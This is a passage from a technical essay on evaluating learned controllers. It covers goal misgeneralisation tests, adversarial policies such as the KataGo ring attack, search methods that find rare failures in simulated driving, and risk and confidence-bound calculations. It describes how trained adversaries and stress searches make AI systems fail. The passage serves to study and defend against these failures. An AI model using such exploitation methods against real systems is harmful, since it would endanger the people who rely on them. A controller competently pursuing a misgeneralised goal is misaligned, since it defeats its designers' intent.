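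Each explanation gives the observed trajectory τ a probability:

P_agent(τ) = Σ w(R) × P(τ | R), summed over possible rewards R

P_device(τ) = Σ w(d) × P(τ | d), summed over possible devices d

Here w is the weight the observer gives each reward or device before seeing the run. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the changed environment, its reward is low and P_agent(τ) is on average greater than P_device(τ), meaning that pursuit of some goal explains its movements better than an unoptimised table does. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the controller is an agent is P_agent ÷ (P_agent + P_device).

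Suppose a robot is in a maze of narrow corridors without loops. It can try to move in four directions, and from any square exactly one of them leads towards a given place. Its goal could be any of 100 places, all equally likely, and a run ends when it reaches that goal. Two invented runs last eight moves each. In the first, the robot goes right, right, up, up, right, right, up, up, and arrives at one of the 100 places. In the second, it alternates between right and left and doesn't arrive at any of them.

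Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes a wrong move with some fixed but unknown probability, and they average over all values of that probability. If k of n moves lead towards a goal, this gives

P(τ | R) = 1/(n + 1) × 1/C(n, k) × (1/3)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and 1/3 appears because each wrong move is one of three. All eight moves of the first run lead to the place where it ends, so that goal alone contributes 1/9 × 1/100, or 0.0011. In the second run, four moves lead towards any other place in the maze and four lead away from it, which gives 1/9 × 1/70 × 1/81, or 0.00002.

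The device senses whether the way ahead is clear, which it always is here, and remembers its last move. For each remembered move, the probability of the moves that followed it is 3! times the factorial of each action's count, divided by (number of those moves + 3)!. Suppose the robot had moved right just before the first run. After a move right, it then went right three times and up twice (3! × 3! × 2! ÷ 8! = 0.0018). After a move up, it went up twice and right once (3! × 2! × 1! ÷ 6! = 0.017). Multiplying these gives 0.00003 for the first run. For the second run, which followed a move left, the same calculation gives 0.0008.

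| | Turning run that arrives | Shuttling run |
|---|---|---|
| P_agent | At least 0.0011 | 0.00002 |
| P_device | 0.00003 | 0.0008 |
| Probability of an agent | At least 97% | About 2% |

In the first run, the robot turned at some junctions and went straight on at others, although they looked the same to the device. A single goal explains all of these choices, but a table can't explain why they differ. In the second run, a two-line table explains everything the robot did, and no goal does.

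Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of trajectory in a grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the controller was an agent for three of them, including the one that reliably went to the wrong place, and 0.07 for the capability failure. However, they generated all four with simple rules meant to imitate each case, so the result shows only that the test can sort clear examples. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals, and that the calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments. For most real controllers, the definition is more useful for deciding what to compare than for calculating a probability.

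A device in this sense can still be predictable. The shuttling robot can no longer navigate competently, but anyone who has watched it for a minute can predict its next move. In a real example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully while its reward became increasingly negative. The first was a capability failure and the second was goal misgeneralisation, but an observer could have learned to predict both.

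Shah and colleagues also require that the controller be capable of achieving the intended goal in the changed environment, a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. If someone moved the coin to a ledge that the character could not reach, an agent that ran to the end of the level would satisfy the agent-or-device definition, but it might only have lacked the skill to reach the coin. As a provisional test of capability, Shah and colleagues ask whether developers could retrain the controller to do the task quickly compared with training one from scratch.

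### Competence and goal as separate dimensions

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes two dimensions of robustness: how well a system keeps its capabilities when conditions change, and how well it keeps its objective. Engineers usually describe robustness with one number, the drop in performance after the change, which makes more robustness always look better. But robust capabilities are an advantage only if the objective is also robust. If it isn't, people might prefer some systems to become completely confused rather than competently pursue the wrong goal.

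Mikulik concedes that neither dimension has an obvious measure. A commenter on his note suggests measuring capability by inferring a reward from what the system does after the shift, training a new system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. The more steps this takes, the more competence the original system has kept. Nobody in the discussion reports having tried it.

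Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how making a controller more competent can worsen the failures caused by a wrong goal. They consider a controller that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how rewarding the result will be. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, the controller will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

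Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a controller crashes in 40 of 100 CoinRun levels and otherwise always heads for the right-hand end, collecting the coin by chance half the time. It then has 40 capability failures and 30 goal failures. Better predictions cut the crashes to 10, and 45 of the 90 remaining runs now miss the coin. Goal failures have risen by half, although the goal has not changed. Successes have also risen from 30 to 45, and whether the new controller is better depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. It helps to report goal failures both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs in which the controller stayed competent. The second figure is 50% before and after, so only the competence has improved.

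Better planning can also reduce both kinds of failure, depending on which part improves. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set themselves targets and estimate whether they can reach them. More accurate estimates make such an agent more competent and less likely to favour a problematic target. Ngo and colleagues warn about a different case, in which a controller gets better at predicting while its judgement of outcomes remains faulty.

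### Can behaviour reveal a goal at all?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object to the whole distinction. They consider an observer who tries to work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is.

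Applied to CoinRun, the argument means that at least three descriptions fit an agent that runs past the coin:

| Goal | Level of competence |
|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | Competent |
| Reach the coin | Incompetent: goes right whatever the goal is |
| Avoid the right-hand end | Perversely incompetent: always picks the worst action for its goal |

Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy. Preferring the simplest description does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that the degenerate descriptions are among the shortest, since each consists of the policy plus something trivial. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row, adds almost nothing to the length. They conclude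 that the observer needs assumptions that it cannot get from behaviour alone.

According to another comment on Mikulik's note, the proof is correct, but people have additional information all the time and can often tell incompetence from a wrong goal by experiment. For example, they can train the system a little further and see what changes.

This reply seems right for an assessor's purposes, but only some experiments provide the missing information. Moving the coin somewhere else just shows more of the agent's current policy, which the proof already assumes is known. Further training can provide new information because it changes the policy. The assessor could reward both the CoinRun agent and an untrained one for collecting coins in random places, and count how many training steps each needs to do so reliably. If the CoinRun agent needs far fewer, it probably already had the necessary skills,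 and it becomes hard to believe that it wanted the coin but could only go right. The assessor still has to assume that fast learning indicates existing skill, but engineers can check this assumption about learning on controllers whose skills they already know.

The objection is also less serious for an assessor than for someone who wants to serve another person's wishes. The designers can tell the assessor the intended goal. And if two descriptions predict the same actions in every environment, as the first and last rows of the table do, the assessor can use either to forecast behaviour. The choice between them matters more when developers have to decide whether to train the controller's skills or change its goal.

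### When several goals fit the same behaviour

A more practical difficulty is that several sensible goals may fit everything the assessor has seen but predict different behaviour after the next shift. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to find the wall at the end of the level. Moving the coin cannot separate these goals, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so a forecast that it would stop there would have been wrong despite fitting all the earlier tests.

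The controller's internal estimates would have supported the wrong forecast. PPO trains a second component, the *critic*, to estimate future reward and guide learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the same goal. When an assessor infers a controller's goal from its internal estimates, it is worth checking that the controller's actions agree with them.

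Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how well an agent's choices in some unfamiliar situations predict its choices in others. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Many of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither. They then tried to summarise each agent's preferences with one score per object:

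P(A rather than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, the scores of A and B differ by 1. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. For each of 108 agents, Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that preferences in new situations can be orderly even though training did nothing to make them so.

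Preferences found in one kind of controller do not necessarily hold in another. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. Features of the first object also still attracted agents after the second stage of training, even when the second object did not share them. An assessor who knows only the latest reward may therefore miss a goal that the controller acquired earlier.

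Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone, using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents in their full data set. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. They tested one network design in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history, so the approach is not yet ready to assess robots.

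The effect of a shift can depend on its size and direction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took agents trained on the corner maze and tested them with the cheese in 122 positions, keeping the walls and the starting point the same. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the agents succeeded in a larger proportion of positions. An agent between the extremes would pass with the cheese in some positions and fail with it in others, so the assessor should test many positions and report the results as a map.

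## Searching for opponents and situations that make the controller fail

Moving the cheese to 122 positions works because the assessor already suspects that position matters. Some triggers are so specific that nobody would think to test them, and ordinary runs almost never produce them. Suppose a trigger appears in one in 10,000 ordinary runs, and the controller never fails without it. A test of 1,000 runs then has a 90% chance of showing no failures. A test of 20,000 runs will show about two failures with nothing obvious in common, so the 0.01% failure rate looks like bad luck.

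Repeating the failed run may not help either. If another driver or player triggered the failure, they may act differently next time, even from the same starting state, so the failure may not recur.

Alternatively, the assessor can run a directed search, in which the controller stays fixed while an optimisation program varies an opponent's behaviour or the details of the situation and keeps whatever brings the controller closer to failure. Once the search finds a failure, the assessor recreates the conditions to see whether it happens again, preferably with small changes, since a sensitive controller may fail only from one exact starting state. It also matters whether a person can describe the conditions well enough for someone else to recognise them, because a recording is enough to reproduce a failure, but an operator needs a description to anticipate one.

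### Opponents that never stand up

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make a particular controller, the *victim*, fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that fixing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the victim becomes part of the world that the opponent acts on:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

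Here T gives the probabilities of the next state when the opponent takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν, and π_ν is the victim's policy. The opponent needs to see the victim's actions but not its internal workings. Treating the victim as fixed is realistic because engineers normally freeze a safety-critical controller after validating it.

The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a line that another humanoid defends. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up or touched the runner. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over.

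Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. With this change, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, though it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78%. Seeing the adversary's body evidently made the runner fall. An assessor can check other controllers in the same way, by holding one input constant and seeing whether the failure disappears.

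The adversaries' success depended on the robots' bodies. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses at once, so the humanoid adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did much worse with four-legged Ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues had expected this, because a victim observes 24 numbers about the position of a humanoid opponent's joints and only 15 for an Ant, which leaves the opponent less to manipulate. The result fits that explanation, but four legs are also steadier than two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

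Anyone who knows that the runner is facing this adversary can predict the result fairly well, but identifying what the runner is reacting to is much harder. An opponent on the ground can't be the only trigger, because a lifeless humanoid presumably collapses too, and the lifeless humanoid almost always lost.

### The KataGo weakness

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against KataGo with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself.

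The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture.

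KataGo also estimates its chance of winning. In the games it lost, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on this estimate would have given no useful warning.

In this case, a person could state the condition that triggers the failure. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to exploit the weakness without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. In ordinary play, the human is the one who gets the head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a match in July 2026 in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving two stones, and said he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.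 The two results aren't directly comparable because the versions and settings differed, but they give an idea of how much difference the trigger makes.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People using the same strategy have beaten both, as well as FineArt and Sai. The strategy probably transfers better when people play it because they can adapt to the program's replies, whereas the adversary keeps planning for KataGo's moves.

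### Later defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program against each new adversary in turn. The third was a new program built around a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which combines information from small neighbourhoods. They tried this because KataGo's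 developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule breaks down on large rings.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
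| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute where several of the researchers worked. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. All the other attacks in the table use rings.

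The rings differ in size, shape and the stones they enclose. For a human player, these differences are minor and none makes the attack much harder to defend against. The defended programs coped with the variants they had trained on but failed on new ones, so the general description "it loses large rings" was a better forecast of the next weakness than the program's record against known attacks. The amount of search also matters. One attack's success rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as much, so the assessor should test a controller at the settings it will use in operation.

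The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose actions the way it does. Training against a varied population might help, but perhaps not enough. *Reinforcement Learning* describes tests of several such methods on a two-player task. Most of the resulting policies were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new opponent trained against each fixed policy eventually won more than half its games.

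Testing defences on old attacks can also make them look better than they are. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. This is an improvement on those games, but Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is easy to defend against, and that a newly trained adversary defeated their own defences.

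### How discovery changes a failure's status

KataGo has been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, have practised against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their search. An observer before the search would have given KataGo a 99% chance of beating an opponent that loses to amateurs. Against the adversary, which wins about 97% of games, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. An observer who knows about the rings and gives the same program a 3% chance scores 0.03.

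The failure became predictable only because the observer learned something. The label "random" is therefore provisional for scattered failures that nobody can explain, since a search may find a condition under which they occur that operators can watch for.

Discovering a failure can also make it more common. Nobody deliberately built rings against Go programs until the researchers published, and then many people did. How often a failure appears in old logs is then a poor guide to how often it will happen in future.

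### Rare failures in driving

A search can vary the situation instead of the opponent, which is useful because many controllers have no opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does this without training an opponent. It searches for settings where a fixed policy for a multiplayer game makes mistakes.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions in a simulated highway scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving truck. The truck used a commercial planner built from rules and optimisation, not a learned policy, but the search treats it as a black box and could be applied to either. At each time step, the search adds an error to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is. If x is the whole sequence of errors and p(x) is its probability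 under an assumed model of the sensors, the aim is to sample from

p(x | collision) ∝ p(x) if x leads to a collision, and 0 otherwise

so that likelier failures turn up more often. Warner and colleagues compared two methods. Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the errors. The agent earns more for probable errors and loses points if the run ends without a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) generates many error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains a generative model on them and repeats.

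Ordinary random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs each, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in 3.1%. These percentages measure how well each search works, not how often the truck would crash. (A much simpler driving model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs, so random testing is enough to expose a poor controller.)

The failures also repeated. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, all 200 further AST runs ended in a collision. They then sorted 300 of the AST failures into three typical error patterns, and replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. A collision required errors that shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but AST had also added earlier, unnecessary errors to the right. Before writing down a trigger, the assessor should therefore remove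 each part of the pattern in turn and check whether the failure still occurs.

### When a search finds nothing

A search gives only a lower limit on how badly a controller can fail. If F(α) is the failure rate under opponent or situation α, then

worst-case failure rate = maximum of F(α) over all α ≥ F(worst α found)

When a search finds no failures, the search itself may have been poor. In Warner and colleagues' preliminary tests, AST caused collisions in 96% of runs when its learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the searching agent, was 0.0003. With the same truck and scenario, it caused collisions in only 3% of runs at a rate of 0.001 or 0.00005. Three of the attackers in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds also did badly against the programs they had trained to beat. The final attacker beat all three programs, so the earlier searches had probably got stuck.

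Attacker settings that work against one controller may fail against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers, all trained by the same method with different settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. An assessor therefore has to retune the search for each controller, and again whenever a controller is retrained.

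A search that finds no weakness is more informative if the assessor first tries the same method on a controller with a known weakness, such as an older version. If the method misses the known weakness, its failure to find another is little evidence that none exists. The report should also state how much computing the search used and what access it had to the controller, so that others can check a claim such as "no attacker found in 500 GPU-days". Tseng and colleagues use the computing needed for a successful attack as one of their definitions of robustness.

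### Failures that may never occur in use

A search for failures can return ones that depend on absurd conditions unless its objective discourages them. *Dynasto* (2026), which combines trained adversarial traffic with a search over starting conditions, argues that tests of driving systems need plausible and varied failures, not just many of them. In the truck study, the failures AST found were much less probable than those DiFS found, and they tended to follow a single pattern. But avoiding four of the nine DiFS collisions would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues blame the other five on the planner.

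How plausible a failure seems depends on the assumed sensor model. Warner and colleagues based theirs on an error limit that a sensor specification might allow, not on measured errors, and they didn't test whether the simulated failures carry over to a real truck. They also assumed that the error at each step is independent of the last. Under that assumption, the chance that 20 errors in a row fall to the left is about one in a million, but a sensor mounted slightly askew could produce such errors on every trip. Assessors should therefore ask which physical faults could produce the same pattern before dismissing a failure because its calculated probability is low.

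How much a failure against an adversarial opponent matters depends partly on whether anyone would behave like that opponent. Go players have a reason to use a trick that wins games. Hardly anyone would lie contorted in front of a warehouse robot to confuse it, but people do fall over, so a test with a fallen person would be worth running even if nobody ever takes the adversary's exact pose.

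## Turning the diagnosis into a risk estimate

A risk estimate combines how often a controller fails with how much harm each failure does, and average performance determines neither. Controllers A and B, which should both stop on a line, have almost the same mean squared error, but A consistently stops about 2 metres past the line while B's stops scatter around it. Suppose that each controller's stopping points follow a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s (0.1 metres for A and 2 metres for B), and that a wall stands w metres past the line. Then

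P(hit) = 1 − Φ((w − m) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average.

| Distance from line to wall | A hits the wall | B hits the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Practically always | 23% of runs |
| 2.0 m | 50% | 16% |
| 3.0 m | Practically never | 6.7% |

Controller A is more dangerous than B if the wall is closer than about 2.1 metres, and less dangerous if it is further away. A's risk also depends heavily on the exact distance. Moving the wall from 1.8 to 2.2 metres cuts A's risk from 98% to 2%, but B's only from 18% to 14%. A 20-centimetre error in the floor plan could therefore make the estimate for A badly wrong, but would hardly affect the one for B. But keeping collisions to about one run in 1,000 takes only about 2.3 metres of clear floor for A, compared with about 6.2 for B.

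The normal distribution is least reliable far from the average. A wall at 3 metres is ten standard deviations beyond A's usual stopping point, and the formula gives a collision probability below one in 10²². This shows only that the ordinary variation in A's stopping point will not make it hit the wall. A worn brake or a wet floor still could, and the formula accounts for neither.

The harm from a failure also depends on whether people can get out of the way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, engineers rate a hazardous event by its severity, people's exposure to it and its controllability. Of the three, predictability affects controllability most. The predictability of A's 2-metre overrun lowers the risk only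 once people know about the overrun and can stand further back.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Equal failure rates can be as misleading as equal average errors. Two fleets of delivery vehicles might each fail on one trip in 10,000. In the *trigger fleet*, a vehicle fails whenever it meets one particular condition, such as a rare kind of freezing fog, which happens on one trip in 10,000. In the *random fleet*, every trip has a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, whatever the conditions. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen trips cannot distinguish the fleets, because each has a 90% chance of showing no failures.

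The difference lies in where the failure rate p comes from:

p = Σ P(x) × F(x), summed over all situations x

Here P(x) is how often situation x occurs in use, and F(x) is the probability that the controller fails in it. For the trigger fleet, F is 1 in the trigger situation and 0 in all others. For the random fleet, F is 0.0001 everywhere. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses a version of this formula in which F is always 0 or 1, because the trained models it considers are deterministic. The failure probability then depends on how often each input occurs. If a change in conditions makes the trigger situation more or less common, the trigger fleet's failure rate changes but the random fleet's does not.

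| Change | Trigger fleet fails on | Random fleet fails on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 trip in 10,000 | 1 trip in 10,000 |
| The trigger becomes 100 times more common | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone produces the trigger on every trip | Every trip | 1 in 10,000 |
| A rule keeps vehicles away from the trigger | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| A second copy of the controller acts as a backup | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

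The rule against the trigger works this well only if the operators always recognise the condition. If they miss it one time in twenty, the trigger fleet still fails on one trip in 200,000.

The last row assumes that a vehicle fails only when both copies do. In the random fleet, the copies fail independently, so their failure probabilities multiply. In the trigger fleet, both copies are in the same fog and fail together. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Failures and Failure Classification* that it can defeat the purpose of having a backup.

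Copies of one controller can also fail in many vehicles at once. Suppose each fleet has 1,000 vehicles that make ten trips a day, so that each fleet averages one failure a day. Suppose also that the fog comes on one day in 1,000, and every vehicle meets it once that day. The trigger fleet then has 1,000 failures on the foggy day and none on the other 999. The random fleet has at least one failure on 63% of days, but the chance of ten or more on a given day is only about one in nine million. A city that can clear five stranded vehicles a day would almost always cope with the random fleet, but not with the trigger fleet on the day of the fog.

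### Measuring the worst cases

Average failures per day are the same for both fleets, so the assessor needs a measure of the bad days. Two common ones come from finance. *Value at risk* at level α is the smallest number of failures that the fleet stays at or below on at least a share α of days. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst days:

CVaR at level α = average number of failures over the worst (1 − α) share of days

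| Failures per day | Trigger fleet | Random fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| 99% value at risk | 0 | 4 |
| 99% CVaR | 100 | 4.4 |
| 99.9% CVaR | 1,000 | 5.7 |

Value at risk makes the trigger fleet look perfect, because 99% of its days are free of failures and the measure doesn't reflect how bad the worst 1% are. CVaR is the average over that worst 1%. In 1,000 typical days, those are ten days, one with 1,000 failures and nine with none, so the CVaR is 100 failures per day. CVaR would also reflect the burnt eggs of the breakfast robot whose median absolute deviation was zero.

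The result depends on the unit the assessor chooses. If the assessor calculates CVaR per trip instead of per day, the two fleets have the same CVaR, because each trip either fails or does not, and the probability of failure is the same in both fleets. The right unit is the one over which the harm accumulates, such as a day's traffic in one city.

The risk estimate also depends on whether the assessor measures the error or the harm. B ranks worse on error, because the worst 5% of its stops average 4.1 metres past the line, compared with 2.2 metres for A. But if the wall is 1.5 metres past the line, A hits it on nearly every run. CVaR for collisions is the same for both controllers, because the worst 5% of runs all end in the wall, so the plain collision rate is more informative.

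CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on the worst cases, which are rare in the data. A record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing no fog day, and the trigger fleet's estimated CVaR would then be zero. Collecting more days of the same kind is an inefficient solution. An assessor who has found the trigger by a directed search can instead estimate separately how often it occurs, for example from weather records, and how many vehicles would encounter it at once.

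### What a failure-free test can show

Assessors often have to estimate a failure rate from tests in which nothing failed. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Engineers and doctors call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 333 trips, thirty times the true rate of either fleet. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trips without a failure. For 99% confidence, the bound after n trips without a failure is about 4.6 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.

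Here, "95% confidence" means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean test would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) contrast this with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the assessor already believes and gives a probability for the rate. Their example is a self-driving car that should be at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show this with 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatal event.

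In the Bayesian version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the rate is already at or below some ambitious target ε. Zhao and colleagues then use the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement. For a test without failures, the distance needed to reach confidence c that the rate is below p is approximately

n ≈ ln[ (c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ) ] ÷ (p − ε)

If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million. Prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but it has to be strong enough to justify 90% confidence. The researchers suggest that this evidence could come from simple backup systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

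Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, that the controller doesn't change and that the tester notices every failure. All four assumptions can fail for learned controllers.

### How the assumptions fail

Distribution shift undermines the assumption that the tests represent actual use, but a weaker bound may still hold if the shift is moderate. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as in the test, then no term P(x) × F(x) can grow more than k-fold, and the bound becomes 3k ÷ n. Suppose a fleet completes 30,000 clean trips and then moves to a city where wet nights are 20 times as common and no other situation increases by a larger factor. The bound rises from one failure in 10,000 trips to one in 500. If the new city has situations that the test could never have included, no finite k applies and this method gives no bound.

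An opponent can cause the most extreme shift by producing the trigger on purpose, as opponents did with KataGo's rings. No number of failure-free runs against ordinary opponents can bound the failure rate against an opponent who is looking for a weakness.

Runs are often less independent than they appear. Suppose an assessor tests the trigger fleet with 1,000 trips within ten days. The test has about a 99% chance of missing the fog and so finding nothing, compared with 90% for trips chosen at random over several years. The trips provide only ten independent samples of the weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this by adding another unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous one failed.

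Dependence between errors can matter even within a single run. Pai describes a system that warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a no-entry sign while taxiing. A neural network checks twelve successive camera images, and the system warns the pilots if the network finds the sign in at least six. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the system would fail to warn about only one sign in 20,000, well within the target of one in 5,000. But suppose the network always recognises 90% of signs and never recognises the other 10%, perhaps because they are faded. It still misses the sign in 10% of images, but the system now fails to warn about one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must verify the system on realistic sequences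 of images.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) makes the same point about cars. If a car's camera system misses an obstacle for a moment, the car can make up for it by braking harder afterwards. If the system keeps missing the obstacle, the car may hit it. In both examples, later steps can correct scattered errors, which makes them much less dangerous than consistent errors at the same average rate.

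Developers also keep retraining their controllers, and strictly speaking, every new version starts with n = 0. Zhao and colleagues note that a fatal accident during testing would probably lead to a redesign, which could make the earlier fatality data obsolete.

Finally, a test without recorded failures may have missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of three and warns readers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The equivalent for a controller is to check what its logs record. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can either allow a car's planned movement or intervene. It can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, and the two errors have very different consequences. They show that if the logs record only that the monitor failed, not how, even an analysis meant to be cautious can reach dangerously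 optimistic conclusions. A needless intervention is also hard to identify, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Random and systematic failures

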